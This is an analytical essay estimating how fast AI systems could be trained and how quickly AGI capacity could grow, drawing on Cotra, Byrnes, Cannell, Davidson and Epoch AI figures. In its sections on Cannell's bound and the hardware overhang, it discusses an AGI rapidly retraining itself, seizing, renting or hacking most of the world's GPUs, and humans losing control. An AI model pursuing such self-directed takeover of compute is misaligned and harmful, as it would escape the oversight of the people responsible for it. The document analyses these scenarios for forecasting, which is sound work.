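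The extra work of learning could account for the gap between 12 days and a month, though he didn't explain it. A pass takes about three times as much arithmetic in training as it does afterwards. Case A's 53 chips could process 30 years of experience in 9 days if the copies only had to run, and in 28 days if they also had to learn. At the 40% efficiency that Dean assumes, training would take 69 days. The developer would also need more than 53 chips, because training requires memory for the adjustments as well as the weights.

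### How copies learn together

Developers call this method data parallelism. Each copy of the network processes a different piece of training data, compares its output with the correct answer, and calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error. The chips then average these changes over all the copies and adjust the shared weights once, which is called an update, or step. In training, the batch is all the data that contributes to one update.

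Language models already depend on this method. At 10 tokens per second, a single copy would need about 95,000 years to read 3 × 10¹³ tokens. Training a model on that much text in 100 days is about 350,000 times faster. Transformers make this easier because the training text already exists, so the chips can process many positions at once.

If 1,000 copies learn in parallel, each one gets only about 12 days of experience. Their shared weights would reflect 30 years of experience, but no copy would have seen how a decision turned out a month later.

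### Counting updates instead of years

A better way to estimate training time is to count updates, because each one has to finish before the next can begin:

training time = (total tokens ÷ tokens per batch) × time per update

A model trained on 3 × 10¹³ tokens in batches of 6 × 10⁷ tokens needs 500,000 updates. At 10 seconds per update, training takes about 58 days.

The 10-second update time depends on how many chips the developer has. For case B, about 1,000 of the accelerators from the worked cases, running at 40% of their rated speed, could complete an update in that time. At the same efficiency, 10,000 could do it in one second and finish training in about six days. The developer can speed up training further by using larger batches, and so fewer updates, or by making each update shorter, though both methods have limits.

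### The critical batch size

The change to a weight calculated from a single passage is partly random, and averaging over many passages makes it more accurate. While batches are small, a developer who doubles the batch size can make each change about twice as large and halve the number of updates. Eventually the average is so accurate that more data barely changes it, just as more interviews add little to an opinion poll that already clearly shows who is ahead. The critical batch size is the size at which the returns from larger batches start to diminish quickly.

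Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) explain in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* why this point moves during training. A poor model makes obvious mistakes, so a few examples are enough to show how to correct it. As the model improves, it takes many more examples to reveal what is still wrong, so larger batches become useful.

Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, tested a formula from 2018 for the tradeoff between data and updates:

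data needed = minimum data × (1 + batch ÷ critical batch)

updates needed = minimum updates × (1 + critical batch ÷ batch)

| Batch compared with the critical size | Data needed, compared with the minimum | Updates needed, compared with the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1.1 times | 11 times |
| Equal | 2 times | 2 times |
| 10 times | 11 times | 1.1 times |
| 100 times | 101 times | 1.01 times |

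At the critical batch size, a run needs twice the minimum data and twice the minimum number of updates. A batch ten times that size cuts the number of updates by 45% but takes 5.5 times as much computation. Adding more chips can't reduce the number of updates below the minimum.

The formula fitted the experiments of Bergsma and colleagues reasonably well, except for very small batches. It implies that the smallest batch always uses data most efficiently, but models trained with very small batches actually do worse. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) proposes a formula that allows for this. It predicts a model's error by adding separate terms for network size, batch size and the number of updates. If the amount of data is fixed, a larger batch means fewer updates, so the best batch size lies between the extremes. One version of the fit implies that a large enough model could predict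 text with no error. This is impossible for real language, and Schaipp takes it as a sign that the formula does not fully capture the effect of network size.

Experiments suggest that the critical batch size depends on the amount of training data rather than the size of the network. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) found this in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, using models of 85 million to 1.2 billion weights. Bergsma and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different training setup. In both studies, the critical batch size grew roughly with the square root of the amount of data. Training on a hundred times as much data therefore allows batches about nine times as large and takes about 11 times as many updates.

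The published formulas give very different batch sizes for a run of 3 × 10¹³ tokens. Schaipp collected most of the formulas in the table, including the "Step Law" and one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The last column assumes that the developer has enough chips to complete an update in one second at any of these batch sizes.

| Formula | What it estimates | Tokens per batch | Updates | Time at one second per update |
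|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | best batch | 160 million | 190,000 | 2 days |
| Zhang and colleagues | critical batch | 49 million | 610,000 | 7 days |
| Step Law | best batch | 29 million | 1.0 million | 12 days |
| Schaipp | best batch | 28 million | 1.1 million | 12 days |
| Bergsma and colleagues, for texts of 2,048 tokens | best batch | 9 million | 3.3 million | 38 days |

The best batch size gives the lowest error for a fixed amount of data, while the critical batch size is larger and trades some of that efficiency for speed. Zhang and colleagues define the critical size more strictly than the formula above, as the size at which a run needs 20% more data than the minimum. Estimates of the best batch size alone differ by a factor of nearly 18. All these formulas come from much smaller training runs, so the assumed batch of 6 × 10⁷ tokens is plausible but uncertain.

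Developers can also measure the limit during a run. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) does this by briefly training several copies of one saved version of the model, each with a different batch size. The estimate is the largest batch size that does not raise the error. The limit followed a consistent trend across model sizes, so measurements on small models could guide the training of large ones.

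These results support Cannell's claim for moderate numbers of copies. Case A trains on 9.5 × 10⁹ passes. If each pass counts as one token, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a critical batch of about 1.1 million passes. If a thousand copies each contribute one pass per update, the batch is far smaller than that, so they should learn nearly as efficiently as a single copy. A batch of the critical size would allow 1.1 million copies, each living for 14 minutes. That might work for learning to recognize objects, but no copy would live long enough to carry out a project. The formula comes from models trained on separate passages of text, and may not apply to a learner whose experience has to come in order.

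A developer in a hurry also has a reason to build a smaller network. More training data raises the critical batch size, and a smaller network finishes each update sooner. Bergsma and colleagues found that, with large batches, models with 266 million weights trained on 80 tokens per weight took less time and computation to train than models with 610 million weights trained on 20 tokens per weight. If the builders of the first AGI are racing a competitor, they may choose a network smaller than the cheapest one to train, and the smaller network would also run faster.

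### The delays within an update

An update takes a certain minimum time no matter how many chips work on it. The signal has to pass through the layers in order, and the calculation of the adjustments then has to go back through them in reverse. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume two multiplications per layer in each direction, each with a delay of 9 microseconds for starting the operation and exchanging the results. For a network of 100 layers:

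shortest update = 4 × 100 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds

About 2 billion such updates fit into three months. With 4 million tokens per update, the model could train on 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens. Developers get the best model from a fixed amount of computation by training on about 20 tokens per weight, so the network could have roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ weights. Training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. By this estimate, adding more chips would not make a larger run possible in three months.

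Efficiency falls well before training reaches the latency limit. In simulations of three-month runs on H100s, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that moving data between chips starts to waste a substantial part of the chips' capacity at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which they estimated was about 100 times the largest run at the time. Developers are also likely to run out of money before the latency limit matters, since a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

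Smaller runs can finish much sooner. At 3.6 milliseconds each, 500,000 updates would take half an hour, but efficiency would fall long before a developer reached that speed. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, the largest efficient run grows with the square of the time available, so a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount for case B, could be shortened to about two days without losing efficiency, using nearly 70,000 H100s. The formula applies to networks that use all their weights for every token, so for case B it gives only an order of magnitude. Training on existing text takes months mainly because developers with more chips usually train larger models instead of training the same model faster.

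Doubling the batch size or halving the number of layers makes the largest possible run four times as large. If batch sizes could grow as quickly as DeepSeek's formula predicts, runs would remain efficient up to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call this rather optimistic. Cutting all delays to a tenth would raise the latency limit a hundredfold. The simulations also assume that no chip ever fails, so their results are optimistic for very large clusters.

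### Learning from long tasks

Waiting is harder to avoid in reinforcement learning, where models learn from their own attempts at tasks. One attempt, from start to finish, is an episode. In the simplest form of the method, many copies attempt tasks with the current weights, and their scores determine the next update. Since a score comes only at the end of an episode, the update has to wait for the episodes to finish:

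shortest training time = number of successive updates × length of an episode

| Length of an episode | Time for 1,000 successive updates | Time if episodes run ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 17 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 1 hour | 42 days | 4 days |
| 10 hours | 417 days | 42 days |
| 1 week | 19 years | 1.9 years |

The figure of 1,000 updates is only an example, and nobody knows how many an AGI would need. With ten-hour episodes, 1,000 updates would take over a year. More copies help because an attempt that ends in plain success or failure provides at most one bit of information, so a developer needs many attempts to find out what works. But a thousand copies that each work for ten hours still take ten hours. The serial speed of one copy therefore matters again, and Cannell's thousand parallel copies are a poor substitute for a thousandfold speed-up in this kind of learning.

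Measurements from 2025 suggest that episodes can already be this long. Denain and colleagues' token counts for GPT-5 imply that one attempt at an hour-long programming task takes between 33 minutes and 5.6 hours at 50 tokens per second, so 1,000 attempts in a row take between 23 and 231 days. At 1,000 tokens per second, the longest attempt takes 17 minutes, plus any time spent waiting for programs to run. If each update required finishing a project as long as the 11-day Bun port, 1,000 updates would take 30 years, as long as a person takes to mature.

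Developers can avoid some of the waiting with asynchronous training, in which the system updates the weights whenever some episodes finish, while other copies continue with older weights. If ten-hour episodes start continuously and the system updates the weights every hour, a thousand updates take 42 days instead of 417. But each finished episode began with weights that are now ten updates old, so the model partly learns from mistakes it may no longer make. Testing new weights on a whole task also still takes ten hours, so in 42 days the system can complete only about 100 full rounds of trying something, learning from the result and trying again.

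Another approach is to divide a long task into short ones. If a ten-hour task has a reliable test after every hour, copies of the model can start from saved intermediate points and practise the ten parts at the same time. This works well for porting software, where a test suite shows how much already works, but less well for scientific research, where it may take months to find out whether an early decision was good.

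Recordings of people's work also reduce the need for long episodes. Cannell's example is VPT, which learned to play Minecraft from about 70,000 hours (eight years) of recorded games before it practised by reinforcement learning. A training system can process thousands of recordings at once, and the model doesn't have to wait for the consequences of its own choices. Recordings are less useful for tasks that nobody has done before.

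Developers would benefit most if a model could train on short tasks and then do long ones. People learn many skills this way. For example, few need to run ten companies before they can run one well. If this works for AI, the first AGI might need only a few long episodes at the end of its training. Otherwise, long episodes could delay the first AGI by years and would limit how quickly AI systems could train their successors.

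### Cotra's lifetime anchor

A human lifetime also gives an estimate of the total computation that training requires. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, the report behind Karnofsky's numbers, asked what it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. For one of her estimates, the lifetime anchor, she multiplied the brain's computing speed by the time a person takes to grow up:

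10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 30 years (10⁹ seconds) = 10²⁴ FLOP

Cotra measured the computation needed to run a model in FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time in which a model processes as much data as a person does in one second. This measure doesn't depend on how fast the hardware runs. A brain simulation running ten times faster than a person would get through 30 subjective years in three calendar years, but it would use the same total number of operations as one running at human speed for 30 years. For a language model, a subjective second corresponds to reading three or four words, or four or five tokens. Case B therefore uses about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, which is 1/2,000 of Cotra's figure for the brain.

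Cotra multiplied the 10²⁴ FLOP by an uncertain factor centred on 1,000, because she did not assume that engineers could match the brain's efficiency at learning. This raises the middle estimate to about 10²⁷ FLOP. She still gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5% in her forecast. She put 65% on three estimates based on a network that would take about as much computation to run as the brain but need far more training data than a person does.

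*Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, an essay by Byrnes, quotes Cotra's two main reasons for doubting that known methods could train transformative AI with as little compute as the lifetime anchor implies. First, the model would have to use only about 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP per subjective second. Cotra thought this quite unlikely, because the model would have to be much more efficient than the brain. Second, developers would have to train it on problems that provide feedback within about 1 to 10 seconds. She thought this somewhat unlikely, because the important abilities probably involve long tasks.

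Her other reason was that companies could already afford the computation. By her estimate, 10²⁴ FLOP cost about $10 million in 2019. DeepMind had already used about 10²³ FLOP to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II. If a little more computation were enough for transformative AI, she argued, somebody would probably have built it.

Later events strengthen that argument against the lifetime anchor's basic estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's figures, the largest training run of 2024 used around 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times that estimate, and did not produce an AGI. The evidence against 10²⁷ is weaker, because at the growth rate they cite, 4.2 times per year, the largest runs would reach that size only in 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a 2025 review which found that Cotra had underestimated how quickly effective computing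 power would grow. Faster growth means that training runs reach every threshold sooner, but it doesn't show which threshold is right.

Cotra's doubts about small models look weaker than they did in 2020. She thought models in Case B's size range were quite unlikely to be large enough, but models of about that size can now do many tasks as well as people. It is still unclear whether such a model could be trained without long waits for feedback, which are what make reinforcement learning slow.

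### Byrnes's defence

Byrnes defends the lifetime anchor under assumptions that Cotra explicitly rejected. He supposes that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm very different from today's neural networks, that people can understand it, and that nobody has discovered it yet. He says he does not fully believe these assumptions but wants to see what would follow from them.

If an AGI uses a brain-like algorithm, it should learn from about as much experience as a brain does, so the data needs of existing networks are a poor guide to its own. Nobody has trained a transformative system for $10 million, but that isn't evidence against such an algorithm, because no company can run an algorithm it doesn't know.

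Byrnes also objects to the factor of 1,000. Cotra supported it partly by noting that manufactured objects often take far more energy to make than their natural counterparts. Byrnes thinks this counts the inefficiency of human technology twice, because Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing speed already describes the speed a computer would need to do the brain's work. He expects the true factor to be below 1 after engineers have worked on the algorithm for a few years, because he thinks carrying out the brain's method directly takes less arithmetic than simulating its neurons.

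The objection about double counting is right about hardware. But the factor of 1,000 also allows for learning algorithms that need more experience than the brain does, and Byrnes assumes that AGI won't have this problem. His argument shows that training could take little compute if researchers find the brain's method, but it gives no reason to think that the first AGI will use that method.

### Preparing and training a new algorithm

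A newly discovered algorithm would need more work before a large training run. The first version might be slow research code that works on only one computer. Engineers would have to rewrite it for many chips, find good settings, and perhaps design new hardware. Byrnes estimates how long this takes from the history of neural networks. AlexNet, the image classifier that made them popular, appeared in 2012. Google's TensorFlow software followed in 2015, then Google's specialised chips and the PyTorch software in 2016. By 2019 OpenAI had trained GPT-2, which has more than a billion weights.

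That took seven years. Byrnes guesses three to six years for a brain-like algorithm, because the data centres, investors and skilled engineers already exist. His estimate excludes the time needed to discover the algorithm. If the first AGI is developed from current language models, most of this work is already done.

Byrnes then estimates how long training would take by comparing it with AlphaStar's, which took 14 days. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP is ten times as large, so it would take 140 days on similar hardware. The system would go through about 80 seconds of experience per second of real time. These estimates hold only if the new algorithm can be split across chips as easily as AlphaStar's.

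Byrnes considered evidence that training might take decades. By AI Impacts' measure of how fast brains and computers move information, the supercomputers of 2015 could not quite simulate a brain in real time. Byrnes replied that this measure treats nearly every signal as a message between chips. If 400 chips each simulated a cube of brain tissue 13.5 millimetres wide, most connections would begin and end on the same chip. He calculated that traffic between chips would then be about a thousand times lower, but warned that one of his inputs could be too low by a factor of more than ten.

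Real-world practice could be a harder limit than communication between chips. If an AGI had to spend 30,000 hours controlling a robot and talking with people, and copies could not share the experience, training would take more than three years even on infinitely fast computers. Byrnes thinks this is very unlikely. He expects developers to rely on videos, books and virtual environments, which they can speed up, and to add a little physical practice at the end.

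The total time also depends on how many full training runs the developers need. Byrnes expects as few as one or two, after many smaller experiments, and believes that OpenAI trained GPT-3 at full size only once. Developers may also be able to improve the partly trained model from an imperfect run instead of starting again. Byrnes gives more than a 25% chance that waiting for training runs would delay transformative AI by less than five years. In 2015, Cannell guessed that the research would take a million trial lifetimes. Many of those trials could run at the same time, so they would raise the cost of the first AGI more than they would delay it.

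## Estimating how fast numbers and speed grow afterwards

After the first AGI starts work, its owners will buy more chips, newer chips will do more work per dollar, and better software will get the same results from less arithmetic. If capacity means the number of copies multiplied by their speed, its growth is the product of three factors:

growth in capacity = growth in spending on chips × growth in performance per dollar × growth in software efficiency

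Differences in the yearly growth rate soon lead to large differences in capacity. In three years, capacity that triples every year grows 27-fold, while capacity that grows tenfold every year grows 1,000-fold.

### One year at low and high rates

Published figures for computing power usually combine the first two factors. Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by an H100's. This total already includes improvements in chips, so multiplying its growth by the growth in performance per dollar would count those improvements twice.

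The two factors account for recent growth. From 2023 to 2025, a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that capital spending by the largest cloud companies is growing about 70% a year. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.49 gives about 2.5, which matches the yearly growth factor Epoch AI reports for new computing capacity since 2024.

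Estimates of how fast the total stock of computing power is growing depend on which chips and years they cover. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown by a factor of 2.3 a year since 2019, and that of all major designers' chips by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022.

Estimates of software progress differ much more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several estimates of how much the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls each year. For pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it falls by a factor of 3 per year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a factor of 1.5 for small models and 2.5 for the largest. For the whole training process, Whitfill and colleagues estimated a factor of 3.5 in 2025, and Ho estimated a factor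 of 10 in 2026. Researchers cannot observe this progress directly, so they usually calculate it as the part of the improvement in models that extra computation does not explain. This means better training data can count as better software.

Better software that reduces training computation also reduces the computation needed to run the model, but by less. Developers train larger networks on proportionally more tokens, so training computation rises with the square of the number of weights. If better software lets a developer reach the same ability with a third of the training computation, the network size and the arithmetic per token can both fall by a factor of √3, or about 1.7.

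| Yearly change | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | 2.3 times | 3.3 times |
| Fall in training computation for the same ability | 1.5 times | 10 times |
| Fall in arithmetic per token | 1.2 times | 3.2 times |
| Growth in capacity | 2.8 times | 10 times |

Most of this growth would be in the number of copies. Erdil's 25% gain in speed per generation of GPUs comes to 12% a year if a generation lasts two years. By his square-root rule, a network 1.2 to 3.2 times smaller runs 1.1 to 1.8 times faster. Together these make each copy 1.2 to 2 times faster after a year. An owner who began with 300,000 copies at 35 tokens per second would then have about 680,000 copies at 43 tokens per second in the low case, or 1.6 million at 70 in the high case. Moving to chips with the weights built in could make the copies much faster, but that gain would come only once.

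The table counts only arithmetic, but memory is often the limit when contexts are long. Hardware has recently improved faster on memory than on arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew by a factor of 2.6. Replacing 3.3 with 4.6 raises the high case from 10 to about 15.

A leading developer can also grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

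### Price per token and price per task

Prices suggest much faster progress than these efficiency estimates do. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task. A price also includes the seller's profit, so a 900-fold fall does not mean the same chips can run 900 times as many copies.

The price of a task can rise even while tokens get cheaper, because:

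price of a task = price per token × tokens used

If the price per token falls to a tenth but a newer model uses 20 times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a conference talk, lists three things that raise the cost: larger models, longer reasoning, and agents that take 20 to 100 turns to finish a task. The total number of tokens processed grows faster than the number of turns, because each turn includes everything that came before it. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, an agent processes 210,000 tokens over 20 turns and about 5 million over 100. Providers still charge for tokens already in the cache, though at a lower rate.

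Falling prices at a fixed level of ability also show how much less it costs to match last year's best model, but customers often want this year's. OpenAI's standard price per output token doubled between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. A year after the first AGI, its owner could probably run the same system far more cheaply, or spend the savings on a more capable one that thinks for longer. OpenAI's own researchers have been spending more. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that their use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month.

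### Cannell's bound on retraining

Some people expect an AGI to improve far faster than these yearly rates suggest. In the "foom" scenario that Yudkowsky made popular, it goes from the ability of one person to that of a whole civilisation within days or hours. Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, called this possible but unlikely. An AGI that designs a better architecture or learning algorithm has to train a new network before it can benefit, so retraining time limits how fast it can improve itself.

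Cannell calculated the limit in three steps:

1. The brain does about 10¹⁴ sparse operations per second, perhaps equivalent to 10¹⁶ dense ones, over a training period of 10⁹ seconds. Allowing for the slow memory of GPUs, he estimated that training a human-level system takes 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP.
2. From Nvidia's revenue and prices, he inferred that the world had fewer than a million high-end GPUs. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, a million of them do about 10²⁶ FLOP per day.
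3. Each further level of ability takes perhaps ten times as much computation as the one before. He noted that the gap between successive GPT models looked more like a hundred times.

If reaching human level takes 10²⁶ FLOP, the next level takes 10²⁷, which would occupy every high-end GPU in the world for 12 days. Cannell thought an AGI might climb three levels in a week if human level takes only 10²⁴ FLOP, but his figures give a little over a day for the first two levels and 13 days for all three.

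Even the faster case requires several unlikely things to happen together. The AGI would have to gain control of most of the world's GPUs, although Cannell guessed that only about 10% were available to rent and that renting all the flagship models would cost over $20 million a day. It would need a large design advantage over every other team. It would also need to train one network across data centres all over the world without losing much efficiency. If it could not, Cannell expected each round of improvement to take 10 to 100 times as long. Making more chips would not help in time, because new GPUs take months or years to produce.

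### The same bound with today's chips

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million of them were running. Cannell uses a speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, about half of an H100's rated speed on 8-bit numbers, which allows for some waste. At that speed, 16 million chips do 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP per day, 16 times as much as the million chips in his calculation.

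The table gives the total time to reach each level above human if all the chips work on nothing else.

| Computation for human level | Chips | One level above | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1 million | 3 hours | 1.3 days | 13 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 million | 10 minutes | 2 hours | 19 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 1 million | 12 days | 4 months | 3.5 years |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 16 million | 17 hours | 8 days | 80 days |
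| 10²⁷ FLOP | 16 million | 7 days | 80 days | 2.2 years |

With 16 times as many chips, developers could reach little more than one extra level in the same time, because each level takes ten times as much computing as the last. The last row also fits current methods better than Cannell's range does. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and it did not produce an AGI. A figure near 10²⁴ remains possible only if researchers find a much more efficient algorithm.

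Hardware growth has weakened Cannell's other conditions more than it has changed the time limit. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 could do more computation per day than all the world's high-end GPUs in his calculation, so an AGI would no longer have to rent or hack most of the world's supply. It also would not need to spread the training over many sites. The computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the largest single site would grow from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to about 1.3 million by November 2026.

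Delays between chips make the shortest times in the table unrealistic. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula for the largest efficient run on H100s, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 20 days and one of 10²⁸ takes two months, however many chips the owner has. Larger batches and faster connections would shorten these times, and an owner in a hurry could also use chips less efficiently to finish sooner. But a single company could now plausibly train a system one level higher within weeks, if it didn't first need experiments to find the better design. Climbing several levels in a week would still require that training a human-level system take hundreds of times less compute than the largest recent runs.

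Cannell's limit applies only to improvement through full retraining. A commenter on his essay imagined a company with AIs that were as good at AI research as its human staff. These AIs would mostly adjust and combine existing networks, and only occasionally train a large one. Cannell replied that large training runs are the main way GPT-like models gain lasting knowledge, because GPUs can process existing text in parallel but are much less efficient when a model has to gather new experience. The commenter thought small adjustments could also store lasting knowledge.

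Another participant expected a hundredfold improvement over 6 to 12 months, give or take a factor of ten. He thought each of the first generations would take a few months and bring less than a doubling. A hundredfold gain takes nearly seven doublings, so later generations would have to come much faster or bring much larger gains.

### Yudkowsky's case for a larger jump

Yudkowsky thinks much better software is possible because evolution produces inefficient designs. In passages that Cannell quotes, he estimates that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit allows, and says that its software is not even 1% efficient. If an AGI could make its own software a thousand times better, it could move up three of Cannell's levels without more chips.

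Cannell answered that the distance to a thermodynamic limit does not show how much a practical design can improve, just as traveling far below the speed of light does not make a car badly designed. He also expects few large gains from software, because evolution arrived at similar neural circuits in several separate lineages and researchers have since rediscovered much the same methods. He also cites video games, where programmers took only a few years to get nearly everything they could out of each new generation of hardware, and no software improvement would let an Atari 2600 run a modern game engine.

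The history of games shows that programmers quickly use up small improvements, but AI developers have been finding large ones for years. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Cannell himself writes that he has found "potential for perhaps a few OOM improvement here or there" (an OOM is a factor of ten). He thinks developers will need most of that improvement just to reach a powerful AGI. If they reach AGI without it, it will still be available afterwards.

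Yudkowsky also argues that chips have an advantage over neurons because they can do a billion operations in sequence each second, while neurons can do only about 100. A serial machine can imitate a parallel one by doing its operations in turn, but extra parallel hardware cannot shorten a calculation in which every step depends on the previous one. An engineer who can use long chains of steps should therefore be able to build intelligence with fewer total operations.

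Cannell replies that doing one operation at a time wastes nearly the whole chip. A GPU has almost 100 billion transistors, and in one clock cycle it can carry out either a single step of an ordinary program or tens of thousands of low-precision operations in parallel. The AI systems closest to general intelligence all use highly parallel networks. Another commenter agreed with Yudkowsky that long chains of serial operations make some useful methods possible, but was about 80% confident that they offer no millionfold advantage on the tasks that matter most.

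Yudkowsky counts operations, while Cannell counts idle circuits. A serial method is more efficient only if it saves more operations than the idle circuits could have done. Some problems meet this test, such as the path-following problems that Mirtaheri and colleagues studied, but no one has shown that most intellectual work does.

Yudkowsky cites AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, as an example of how suddenly such a jump can come. It surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. Cannell pointed out that it used 5,000 of Google's chips and played far more games than a person could in a lifetime. A small network can also learn everything there is to predict about a Go board, whereas larger networks keep getting better at predicting the real world. A critic objected that AI had also beaten people at Dota 2, a much more complicated video game. Cannell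 considered it only slightly more complicated, since a single cheap processor core can simulate it perfectly.

Some readers of Cannell's 2022 essay thought he overstated the importance of energy, because electricity costs little compared with the value of intellectual work. Cannell estimated that energy makes up only about 0.1% of the cost of a human worker, but concluded that an AGI could not compete if it used 10,000 times as much energy as a person. He estimated that each copy would use about a kilowatt, which costs about 10 cents an hour if electricity is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a copy's work is worth $50 an hour, it could use about 500 times as much power before the electricity cost more than the work was worth.

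The price of electricity would therefore do little to slow early growth, but limited supply could eventually slow it. A billion copies at a kilowatt each would need a terawatt, close to a third of the electricity the world now generates. One reader thought growth would have to pause at a billion brain-equivalents until the world produced more energy. Another replied that people would have lost control long before then.

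### Late software and plentiful hardware

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued in 2010 that the speed of the transition depends on whether hardware or software is the last missing piece. If hardware is last, developers will build the first AGI as soon as anyone can barely afford to run it, and the number of copies will grow only as chips get cheaper. If software is last, chips keep improving and accumulating while researchers search for the right algorithm. When they find it, this surplus of computing power, called a hardware overhang, lets them run many copies at once, or faster ones.

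Each year of delay makes the overhang larger. If computing power grows by a factor of 2.3 to 3.3 a year, an algorithm that arrives five years later can run on 64 to 390 times as much of it.

The size of the overhang also depends on how much computing power the algorithm needs. If Byrnes is right that one gaming GPU is enough, the chips running at the end of 2025 could have supported more than ten million AGIs as soon as somebody found the method. But if the first AGI comes from scaling up today's models, its developer will already be using much of the hardware it can get. Cannell expects training it to require a supercomputer at least as large as the one used for GPT-4, and points out that no computer is several orders of magnitude larger than that. OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025, so even taking over all the others would have multiplied its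 computing power by less than ten, which is at most one level in Cannell's terms.

### Davidson's model

An economic approach to the same question models how spending grows and how research and investment improve chips and software over time. Tom Davidson built a model of this kind in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for Open Philanthropy. He asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

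Davidson measures the distance from 20% automation to full automation in effective compute, which is the computation in the largest training run multiplied by software efficiency. His best guess is that full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute, although he considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. If human investment alone raises effective compute about threefold a year, the transition takes eight years. A more detailed model of investment lengthens this to 12 years, and adding AI's own contribution to research and the economy shortens it to five. When he varied all the uncertain inputs together, the median was about three years, with a 10% chance of less than ten months and a 10% chance of more than 12 years.

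Recent growth has been faster than the rate in Davidson's simple calculation. Cunningham and colleagues cite a four- to fivefold yearly increase in training computation. With software improving threefold a year, effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold a year and covers his 10,000-fold gap in about three and a half years, even without extra help from AI. This growth depends on increases in spending that developers may not be able to sustain.

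Most of the transition in Davidson's model comes before AGI. His best guess is that going from AGI to systems far better than people at nearly everything would take less than a year. He reasons that AGI would increase the effort going into software research more than tenfold, at a time when software efficiency already doubles about once a year. If ten times the effort always produced ten times the progress, efficiency would double ten times in a year, growing about a thousandfold. Real gains would be smaller if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if researchers cannot get enough computing power for their experiments. The model leaves out shortages of data and delays in training and deploying new systems.

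### Whether AI research can accelerate itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether AI already speeds up its own development enough for the process to sustain itself. In their model, better software produces more capable AI, which adds to research effort, which produces better software. Progress keeps accelerating without any growth in chips or human staff if:

return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability from better software > 1

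They estimate the first term by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the term is about 1. For the third term, they measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying effective compute by 2.7 raises the score by about 6.5 points. Each additional point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

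Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when coding agents had no clear benefit. Engineers at Anthropic have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

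Feedback below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9% per point, the product of the three terms is about 0.56. If training computation stayed fixed while other research inputs kept growing, their model implies that software would eventually improve 2.3 times as fast as it would without feedback.

The conclusion depends on which estimate of software progress is right. The next table repeats the calculation for each published rate, assuming in every case that research effort triples each year.

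| Yearly software progress | Return to research | Gain in effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (Gundlach and colleagues, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (Gundlach and colleagues, largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (Ho and colleagues) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (Whitfill and colleagues) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times (Ho) | 2.1 | 7% |

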